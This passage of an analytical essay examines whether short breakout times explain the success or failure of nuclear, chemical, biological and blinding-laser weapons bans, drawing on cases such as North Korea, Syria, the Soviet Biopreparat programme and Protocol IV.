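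These goals resemble the response window, but they don't set aside time for a response. The agency's estimates for the most dangerous materials run from days to weeks, so inspectors could meet the monthly goal and still discover a diversion after the state had finished. Visiting every few days would close the gap, but members have mostly not wanted to pay for it. The deal with Iran was unusual because it both kept Iran's uranium in the slowest category and put inspectors in its plants far more often than normal.

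Timeliness goals also help only with material that inspectors know about. Allison and Herzog recall that the safeguards system largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, which came to light in 1991 after the Gulf War. Iraq had spent years on it without making a weapon, so other treaty members had plenty of time to respond but did not know they needed to. The discovery led the IAEA to seek wider inspection rights under the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept.

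### States that could build a bomb

Japan is the usual example of a state with short latency and no weapons. It has enrichment technology and a reprocessing plant under construction, and its government reports owning about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Britain and France. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and has kept to it. How long Japan would take to build a weapon is less certain than people often assume. In 2006 the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on an internal government study, which estimated that a prototype warhead would take three to five years. Japan's breakout time is very short by the usual definition, which counts only the time needed to produce the material for a weapon, but the study's estimate for building a weapon is longer than most estimates for Iran.

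Japan could build a nuclear weapon quickly but has kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would be surprising if breakout time in the usual sense decided whether bans hold. Constant inspection is part of the explanation, since Japan could not easily divert plutonium without the IAEA noticing. Most accounts give more weight to its alliance with the United States, which promises to defend it with American nuclear weapons, and to public opposition since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Both give the government reasons not to want a bomb, and so to keep the treaty however quickly it could make one.

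Data on nuclear latency suggest that Japan is not unusual. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset in 2015 that covers enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. Of the 31 countries they counted as having developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons, 21 did not go on to acquire them. But the dataset includes small laboratory plants, and it records whether a country had a plant, not its breakout time, so it cannot show whether a country one week from a bomb is more likely to finish than a country one year from it.

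In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke analysed starting a weapons programme separately from possessing weapons. They found that technical capability and security threats helped predict which states started programmes, while possession depended more on security threats, economic capacity and domestic politics. Technical capability seems to matter most when a government is deciding whether to try. In all such studies, a link between plants and bombs need not mean that the plants created the temptation, because governments that want a bomb build the plants to get one.

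The evidence on whether latent nuclear capacity prevents conflict is mixed. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that other states were less likely to start militarised disputes with countries that had this capacity, which is roughly what Schell's weaponless deterrence would predict. But rivals have also attacked such countries, as Israel did Iraq in 1981. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined attacks on nuclear programmes that governments carried out or considered between 1941 and 2000. These were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The result depends heavily on a handful of cases because few attacks were carried out, but it fits the later attacks on Iran and the absence of attacks on Japan.

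### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea is the only state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and built nuclear weapons. It joined in 1985. When inspectors checked its first declaration in 1992, they found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors.

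The freeze lasted eight years even though breakout time was short. About 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in storage at Yongbyon throughout, and American officials believed that the rods held enough plutonium for several weapons and that North Korea could extract it within months. IAEA inspectors lived near the site and watched the rods. The freeze supports the narrower version of the hypothesis, in which quick detection makes up for quick breakout. But it covered only the plutonium route. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the agreement collapsed.

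In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

Other governments therefore knew about the breakout from the start, almost four years before the test. That was far longer than the year the Iran deal was meant to provide, but still not enough. China was unwilling to let North Korea collapse, Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and the United States was preparing to invade Iraq when the crisis began. The other governments held several rounds of talks, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until after the test. Ikle's warning about what follows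 detection explains this failure better than breakout time does. Another year or two might have helped only if those governments had been ready to use it.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

American and Soviet negotiators tried to secure warning time long before anyone applied the idea to Iran. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each country gave up any defence of its whole territory against long-range missiles. The treaty allowed each two small defensive sites, which they cut to one in 1974. The negotiators feared that one side might secretly prepare a national defence, deploy it quickly, and then feel safe enough to threaten a nuclear attack.

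The negotiators concentrated on large radars because these were the slowest part of a national missile defence to build. A factory could make interceptor missiles indoors, but a radar able to track many warheads was a huge building that took years to complete and that satellites could photograph. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors and easier to attack. It also capped the power of most other large, electronically steered radars. While both sides followed these rules, neither could have a national defence without giving the other years of notice.

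The rules worked roughly as intended in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. American satellites spotted it in 1983, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. It was still unfinished when the Soviet government agreed in 1989 to take it down. Because the radar took so long to build, the Reagan and Bush administrations could argue over it for years without facing a new Soviet defence. Of the nuclear cases, this one best supports the breakout explanation.

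The treaty ended because the United States wanted some of the defences it banned and was willing to say so. Russia had not built a national defence in violation of it, and the United States did not need surprise. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, saying that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the first interceptors went into silos in Alaska two years later. This long lead time probably made the withdrawal less alarming for Russia, which called it a mistake but did not expect a few interceptors to stop its own large arsenal. Russia's main formal response was to announce, the day after the treaty ended, that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to cut nuclear warheads that had never entered into force.

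## What do the bans on chemical and biological weapons show?

Making weapons-grade uranium takes large plants that outsiders can find and watch. Chemical and biological weapons have no such bottleneck, because the skills and much of the equipment needed to make them are also used to make pesticides, medicines and vaccines. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing inspectorate, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The two kinds of weapon are about equally quick to remake, so if breakout time decided whether bans hold, the two bans should have similar records. If inspection mattered more, the chemical ban should have done clearly better.

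| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Declarations | Compulsory, and inspectors check them | Yearly reports that nobody checks |
| Routine inspections | 200 at industrial plants in 2025 | None |
| If a member suspects another | It can demand an inspection anywhere | It can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Staff | Several hundred | A handful |
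| Gravest known breach by a member | Syria, from 2014 | Soviet Union, from the start |

### Declarations, destruction and visits

The chemical convention had 193 members in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it. A government that joins must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. It must then destroy the weapons and either destroy or convert the plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, verify the work. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

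This lengthened breakout times considerably, because an army that could have used stored shells the same day now has to make them first. But the convention is not designed to make breakout slower than an ordinary chemical industry allows. If a member converts an old weapons plant to civilian use, the plant must be no easier to convert to weapons production than any other civilian plant. Going further would have meant capping the chemical industry, as the 2015 deal capped Iran's centrifuges, and few governments would have accepted that.

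The convention relies on visits instead. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Seventy were at plants that handle chemicals on the convention's three risk-ranked lists, and 130 were at other chemical plants. Roughly 5,000 plants worldwide are open to inspection, so at this pace the average plant would be inspected once every 25 years, though inspectors visit the riskiest far more often. Visits this rare cannot reliably catch a violation that takes months, so their main effect is to discourage cheating at declared plants.

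The convention has a stronger tool for hidden sites, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Nobody has ever asked for one. A government that did would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and it would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

### What Syria kept back

Syria joined the convention under pressure in September 2013, a month after its army killed more than 1,400 people with sarin, a nerve agent, in the Ghouta district outside Damascus. The Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* describes the plan that the United States and Russia brokered and the Security Council imposed. Syria had to join the convention, declare its stocks and give them up. Foreign ships took the declared chemicals away in 2014, other members destroyed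 them, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production plants Syria had declared.

Syrian forces used chemical weapons again the same year. Many of the attacks used chlorine, which countries need for ordinary purposes such as treating drinking water. The convention bans chlorine as a weapon but cannot require anyone to give it up, so a government that already has it needs hardly any time to break the ban. Syrian jets also dropped sarin on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in the spring of 2017, although sarin, unlike chlorine, has almost no legitimate use and Syria was supposed to have none left.

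Most of the evidence suggests that Syria had never fully given up its capability, rather than that it had rebuilt it in under three years. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW concluded in October 2017 that whoever made the Khan Shaykhun sarin had very likely used material from Syria's original stockpile. More evidence came after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, lists over 100 places that may have been part of the programme, beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. Inspectors had just found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them.

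The aerial bombs are of the kind that Syrian jets dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026), and the rockets are of the type that hit Ghouta in 2013. The rockets may have been made later, though, because a factory could have kept producing the same design. Inspectors also found two chemical warfare agents in samples from decaying buried barrels. The decay suggests old stock but doesn't give a date.

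There are also signs that Syria tried to rebuild. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Israel had twice bombed Syrian sites because its intelligence officers believed Assad was trying to restart production. The two explanations, concealment and rebuilding, are compatible. A government that has kept ingredients, munitions and expert staff can restart much faster than one that has truly disarmed, so what Syria hid in 2013 would also have shortened its breakout time. Any estimate of that time based on its official declaration would have been far too long.

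The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme may never be known. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the Syrian authorities not to move them, but the cylinders were gone when inspectors reached the base in January 2026, reportedly taken to a scrapyard for destruction. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, reports that Israel bombed several known weapons stores after Assad fell, and quotes Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, as doubting that there will ever be "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

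The new government's cooperation has still achieved more in two years than the OPCW did in the previous ten. By mid-2026 Syria had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 24 November that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

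### Detection without a remedy

The inspectors began questioning Syria's declaration in 2014 and eventually listed 26 problems with it, some involving large quantities of weapons that Syria might have hidden. By May 2026 they had resolved seven. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) blames "11 years of obstruction by the former regime". The inspectors could see that Syria's figures were inconsistent, but they could not force Assad to give them the access they needed.

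Other governments couldn't either. Russia, which was fighting on Assad's side, used its Security Council veto to end the joint UN and OPCW investigation in late 2017. The United States bombed Syrian targets after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and again with Britain and France after a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had, and Syria did nothing. The members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, a penalty that Newsday notes no member had ever received. The suspension came seven years after the first breaches and did Assad very little harm. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that Syria got its vote back in July 2026 because of a "change in circumstances".

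Establishing who was responsible took even longer in some cases. In January 2026, the OPCW published its finding on a gas attack at Kafr Zeita that had injured 35 people in October 2016. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the gas cylinder. With a response that slow, no realistic breakout time would have given the other members time to act.

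Libya's experience was similar. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the convention in 2004 and declared a stockpile, and inspectors were supervising its destruction when a revolution overthrew him in 2011. The new authorities then found chemical weapons that he had not declared. In both countries a change of government exposed the hidden weapons, which suggests that routine inspection is weak against a government determined to conceal them.

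### Poisonings and gas at the front

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Just over five months later, somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a military-grade nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and The Washington Times (2020) reports that the US State Department certified Russia to be in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a nerve agent of the same family in the opposition leader Alexei Navalny after he fell ill in August 2020. He recovered, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments said their investigations had found that he was poisoned with a lethal toxin and died from it. Russia denies all of these accusations.

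As with Syria, outsiders cannot tell whether the nerve agent came from an undeclared stock or from new production. The difference hardly matters for an assassination, because one laboratory can hold enough and the convention lets members keep small amounts for research into protection. Russia could probably supply an assassin without building anything, but to supply an army it would have to restart production on a scale that others might notice.

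In Ukraine, the most common accusation concerns riot control agents, which police forces may legally hold but which the convention forbids as a method of warfare. In reports from three visits, the OPCW confirmed that battlefield samples contained a riot control agent. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches since 2022. The United States (2025) also accuses Russia of using a more dangerous chemical, and accuses Sudan and Iran of breaking the convention. Russia makes its own accusations against Ukraine.

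Members disagree about what the OPCW may do with such evidence. In Syria it has a mandate to identify who used chemical weapons. Britain thinks existing mandates allow this in Ukraine too, but the organisation's leadership says members would have to decide case by case. The leadership also says the OPCW cannot investigate Sudan on its own initiative. The OPCW can therefore confirm the use of a banned chemical without identifying who used it, which delays any response.

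### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, without waiting for a treaty or asking other countries to do the same. He said publicly that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, who reconstructed the decision from declassified papers in 2009, also found more practical reasons. Officials doubted that the weapons would work reliably in battle, since they act slowly and depend on the weather. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that could make small countries dangerous.

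In the same announcement, Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the American stockpile for retaliation. The United States made new chemical weapons as late as the 1980s. Both technologies overlapped with civilian industry, and the public disliked both weapons, but American commanders thought gas might be useful in a European war and had little use for germs. This difference in military value probably explains why the biological treaty came two decades before the chemical one.

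It also helps explain why the biological treaty has no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins except in types and amounts that peaceful purposes justify. The United States accepted this without verification partly because it was giving up the weapons anyway and could respond to an attack by other means, so a country that cheated would gain little advantage over it. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory and was content with a treaty that didn't require them.

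### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Within about two years of signing, it set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide an enlarged weapons programme. The programme, including military laboratories, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth and said so in 1980, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet account plausible until they could study the outbreak on site in the 1990s.

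Much of the programme was capacity held in reserve. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history, describe plants that would switch to making weapons if Moscow ordered mobilisation. In peacetime such a plant might make an ordinary civilian product, and an inspector walking through it could have seen a legitimate factory, because the violation lay partly in the plans for its use. By keeping these plants ready, the Soviet Union deliberately gave itself a short breakout time to a large arsenal.

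Western governments learned the scale of the programme in October 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Even if biological weapons had taken ten years to make, the other members would have found out too late. They were then slow to respond. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they did not want a public quarrel to upset the end of the Cold War. Ikle had warned about this kind of competing priority.

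President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to them. The US government still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Some Soviet participants later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too and that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. It is hard to judge how widely people in Moscow believed this and how much it served as an excuse. The treaty gave the United States no way to prove them wrong. Verification also protects honest members from baseless suspicion. This protection may matter most when rebuilding is quick, because even an honest rival could become dangerous within months.

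### The protocol of 2001

The Soviet revelations and inspectors' findings in Iraq persuaded the members to try adding verification to the treaty. Negotiations began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. It would have required members to declare certain laboratories and plants. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random and could have investigated suspicious activity or outbreaks.

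The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because they would work at undeclared sites, and that visits would expose American drug companies' trade secrets and details of American defences against germ weapons. The risk to defensive secrets is particularly serious because defensive work needs some of the same pathogens and skills as offensive work. Several other governments also had doubts, but the American refusal meant they did not have to voice them.

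Supporters of the protocol could point out that chemical companies had similar secrets and had adapted to inspections. They also thought that even imperfect visits would force a violator to build secret sites, which costs money and creates more witnesses. The chemical record partly supports both sides, since inspections have not ruined the industry but have also not exposed a hidden programme at a declared plant.

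After the 1991 Gulf War the Security Council banned Iraq from having chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and sent inspectors who could go almost anywhere. These inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have offered, but Iraq still hid the offensive part of its biological programme for four years. It admitted to it in July 1995 because of the evidence the inspectors had collected.

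The members have not returned to the draft. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda, and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. President Trump promised at the United Nations in September 2025 to lead work on a verification system that used AI. The group was still meeting in Geneva in December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that artificial intelligence and new biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop such weapons. If he is right, breakout times are falling while detection is no faster.

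### Published times for Iraq

Few official estimates of how quickly a state could resume making chemical or biological weapons are public, and the best known concern Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* quotes a 1999 American intelligence report to Congress, written soon after inspectors had left. According to the report, the United Nations thought Iraq could restart both its chemical and biological programmes "within a few weeks to months", and without inspectors it was hard to know whether Iraq had done so.

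After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American and British team of more than a thousand people, searched Iraq and questioned its scientists. The group reported in September 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its old stocks and had not restarted large-scale production. It judged that Iraq could have re-established an elementary biological programme within a few weeks to a few months of deciding to. It also reported that a minister had told Saddam Hussein that his experts could produce one chemical agent within six months, and that other agents would take longer. Another Iraqi expert thought a makeshift effort could start within days.

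| Source of the estimate | Programme | Time |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, as reported to Congress in 1999 | Chemical and biological | A few weeks to months |
| Iraq Survey Group, 2004 | Elementary biological | A few weeks to a few months |
| Iraqi minister, as reported by the Survey Group | One chemical agent | Up to six months |
| Iraqi expert, as reported by the Survey Group | One chemical agent, makeshift | A few days |

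These figures are rough and untested, and the chemical estimates alone range from days to half a year. They describe one country, which had experienced scientists but an economy weakened by sanctions. An "elementary" programme might produce too little to affect a war, and a country that has started making an agent may not yet have weapons its army can use. The minister also had reasons to please Saddam, or at least not to disappoint him later. Still, the estimates suggest that the two kinds of programme would have taken broadly similar times to restart, and far less than a nuclear programme starting without fissile material.

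Iraq had no inspectors from December 1998 until November 2002, many times longer than these estimates, and the Survey Group found no sign that it was restarting its biological programme. Saddam's reasons seem to have been political. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the war, the Survey Group believed he wanted sanctions to end while keeping the ability to rebuild afterwards. Like Iran from 2022 to 2025, Iraq was close to a banned capability for years and did not take the last step. Fear of getting caught helped restrain Saddam, because exposure would have kept the sanctions in place and might have brought an attack.

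But Saddam's restraint did not prevent an invasion. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that belief helped to justify the war. Only a few of Saddam's closest advisers had known about some of his decisions to destroy the stocks. A recent inspection can reassure other governments for some time if a weapon takes years to rebuild, but only very briefly if it takes weeks. A short breakout time can therefore make a ban less stable even when nobody is breaking it, because suspicious governments may act on what a rival could have done since the last inspection.

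### Why the two records differ

Which ban has done better depends on the standard. Inspectors verified the destruction of all declared chemical stockpiles, but nobody verified the end of the biological arsenals. The larger secret violation was also of the biological treaty, since the Soviet programme was many times the size of Syria's. But states have used chemical weapons repeatedly since 1997, while there is no well-documented case of a state using biological weapons in battle since 1975.

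If the Iraqi estimates are even roughly right, chemical and biological weapons take about equally long to remake, so breakout time cannot explain much of the difference between the two bans' records. The estimates also make the response window look negative for both weapons, because a programme would take a few months and governments took years to respond to the violations in Syria and the Soviet Union. Most members of both treaties still appear to comply, although a negative window implies that both bans should have collapsed.

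Inspection explains the chemical convention's record on destroying stockpiles. Without it, the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles in the world, would have had little reason to trust each other's claims about them. Inspectors also had doubts about Syria within a year of its joining, while outsiders needed a defector to learn the extent of the Soviet biological programme. But inspection also makes the two conventions harder to compare. A treaty with inspectors will have more known violations than one without, so the biological convention's record may look better than it is.

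Military value explains better than inspection why chemical weapons are used more than biological ones. Gas works immediately, in a place the attacker chooses, and it can drive people out of basements and tunnels that shells do not reach. It has much less effect on soldiers with masks and training, and Assad used it mostly on rebels and civilians who had neither. A disease spreads slowly and may come back across the front line, so it is much less useful to a general. It would suit an attacker who wanted to hide who was responsible, and such an attack might never enter the record.

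The choice of victims also fits Schell's expectation that violators will avoid attacking those who could retaliate in kind. Syrian rebels, Ukraine and exiled dissidents had no chemical weapons. Earlier cases look similar. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s, while the European powers did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, even though they had plenty. However, the victims were usually poorly protected against gas too, so attackers who cared only about military effect would have chosen the same targets. No one responded to Syria's attacks by threatening to rebuild a chemical arsenal. The United States used conventional missiles, the sort of response Bollfrass had in mind for nuclear violations.

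Revulsion has probably helped both bans. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that military usefulness alone cannot explain how rarely states have used gas, and that people came to see it as a weapon civilised countries do not use. Assad, the Soviet leadership and the Russian government all denied the violations they were accused of, which they would have had little reason to do if violations carried no disgrace. Yet revulsion did not stop any of them. It seems to work best on the large majority of governments, which have little to gain from these weapons.

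Ikle's prediction that unpunished violations weaken a ban is harder to assess. When Egel and Vaynman wrote in 2021, few governments had copied Syria. Since then, Ukraine has reported thousands of Russian breaches, and the United States has accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in its civil war. Russia had watched the Syrian case as Assad's ally and knew how little the OPCW's members could do. But armies have used tear gas in many wars when it seemed useful, and Russia might have used it in Ukraine even if Assad had been severely punished.

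## Why has the ban on blinding laser weapons held?

Modern armies own many lasers that can damage eyes, and no inspector checks how they use them. Yet there is no well-documented case of a state using a laser weapon designed to blind people since the ban took effect on 30 July 1998. This suggests that a short breakout time is not enough on its own to make a ban fail.

The ban is Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. A copy of the United Nations list of parties to the protocol on vLex, a legal database, shows 109. *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) lists the ban on use as customary law, which would make it binding on other states too.

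### What the protocol forbids

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are using the naked eye or ordinary glasses, even if blinding is only one of the weapons' combat functions. Members must not transfer such weapons to anyone, and must take "all feasible precautions", such as training, to avoid blinding people with their other lasers.

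| Act | Status under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using a laser weapon designed to blind permanently | Forbidden |
| Selling or giving one to anybody | Forbidden |
| Developing, making or storing one | Allowed |
| Dazzling somebody temporarily | Allowed |
| Aiming a laser at cameras or sensors | Allowed, even if it incidentally blinds somebody |
| Blinding somebody who is looking through binoculars | Disputed |

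The dispute in the last row arises because a laser aimed at binoculars harms the person holding them, not the binoculars. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, argues that such blinding is deliberate, so the exception for attacks on equipment cannot excuse it. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for the ban. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, concludes that the law, read literally, covers only lasers used against the naked eye. The wording supports Arkin's reading, but Doswald-Beck's is closer to what most delegates wanted.

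The protocol has no provisions for verification. It bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers, but a government can lawfully build and store them. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria's proposal that members should at least consult each other about problems was also dropped for lack of time. In 2006 the members of the parent convention agreed to consult about compliance and to file voluntary reports, but not to allow inspections.

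### How the ban came about

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973 but made no progress for twenty years. When it raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, Doswald-Beck recalls, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. American military lawyers decided in 1988 that blinding enemy soldiers with lasers was lawful. In an opinion reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, they cited the failure of Sweden's proposals as evidence, reasoning that nobody would need a new rule against something already illegal.

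The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, partly to answer officials who said it was better to be blind than dead. In 1994 it published a brochure with a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, identified ten American laser weapon programmes, most of them unknown to Congress. That spring the Chinese company Norinco had offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the laser's main uses. Doswald-Beck thinks such news helped the campaign, because governments could no longer regard the weapons as a distant prospect.

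At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, only the United States opposed a protocol. Like Britain, it worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with an ordinary rangefinder might face war crimes charges. In July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding. On 31 August the US Army still awarded a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations for a ban.

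Perry's wording became the core of the protocol, which delegates in Vienna adopted on 13 October. The day before, the Pentagon had announced that it was cancelling the laser rifle. China, whose position had been unclear until the conference began, supported the ban, and Norinco appears to have taken its laser off the market.

### How quickly could an army field them?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate, in weeks or months, of the breakout time for blinding lasers. The public evidence suggests that an army could immediately start using its existing lasers to blind people, but would need longer to equip its troops with purpose-built weapons.

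Soldiers use lasers to measure distances and to mark targets for other weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) found no technical line between these devices and laser weapons, and distinguished them by their purpose. The US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008) accepts that virtually any laser can injure eyes in the wrong circumstances. The US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center thought that tank rangefinders or other lasers had probably injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, and that soldiers had possibly used them to blind people on purpose. A 1997 CIA document reported more than 4,000 Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers and cited the number as a sign that Iraq had used some of the lasers to injure people deliberately. The usual description of blinding lasers as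 a weapon banned before anyone had used it is therefore doubtful.

Purpose-built blinding lasers were less ready than campaigners sometimes implied. An ICRC statement published by the Acronym Institute described them as "on the verge of large-scale production" before the ban. But according to Human Rights Watch, states had worked on them for at least twenty years and none had fielded them in significant numbers, though the United States had spent over $400 million by some estimates. Weight and cost were still problems. The ICRC expected a mass-produced weapon to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, while the American laser rifle cost at least $85,000. Legal doubts and competing priorities also caused some of the delay. Lasers have improved greatly since then, so an army that wanted these weapons today could probably get them sooner.

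### Disputed incidents

Just before the protocol entered into force, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that American "dazzlers", lasers meant to disrupt sight temporarily, might actually be blinding weapons. Some appeared to be modified versions of the weapons the Pentagon had just given up. A laser that only dazzles a distant person may blind someone closer. The Senate committee nonetheless considered dazzlers lawful, including those American troops used in Iraq to warn drivers approaching checkpoints, because they were not designed to blind permanently.

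Most of the best-known recent incidents happened at sea or in the air. *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook* (Blandin and Friis, 2025) describes China's navy and coast guard using lasers to harass other countries' crews. In February 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese laser had temporarily blinded sailors on one of its coast guard ships, while China said it had only been measuring the ship's speed and distance. The United States complained in 2018 of minor eye injuries to two pilots near China's base in Djibouti. Australia and Germany later accused Chinese warships of aiming lasers at their aircraft, and in November 2025 Britain accused a Russian ship of aiming lasers at its pilots.

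None of these incidents was a clear breach of the protocol. The states involved were not at war with each other, and the protocol's ban on use applies only in armed conflict. Austria had proposed extending the ban to peacetime, but the members agreed only that it should also cover civil wars. Even in wartime, temporarily dazzling someone would be lawful unless the device was designed to blind permanently.

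Two other reports concern devices closer to the banned weapon. In 2003, American forces in South Korea suspected that North Korea had pointed a laser of the Norinco type at two of their helicopters. Nobody was hurt, and North Korea had not joined the protocol. If China supplied the laser after joining in 1998, the transfer may have been a breach, but there is no public proof that it did. In December 2015, the Chinese army's newspaper described portable "blinding" lasers in Chinese service. Possessing them is lawful, and "blinding" may have meant dazzling people or disabling sensors.

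A breach could also be hard to prove. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier looking through a rangefinder saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight of one eye. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995), the ICRC counted him among the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. Doctors found injuries consistent with laser burns, but such injuries do not reveal whether the laser was a weapon or another rangefinder, or whether anyone meant to blind him. A handful of breaches since 1998 could have gone unrecognised, but widespread use would have injured many soldiers and been much harder to miss.

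### Why states have left these weapons alone

The narrower version of the hypothesis, which relies on the response window, explains this ban no better than the simple version does. An army can turn a rangefinder on enemy soldiers with no preparation that outsiders could detect, so the window is effectively zero. The members also haven't agreed on a punishment that might deter a violator. The ban's survival must therefore depend on states not wanting to break it.

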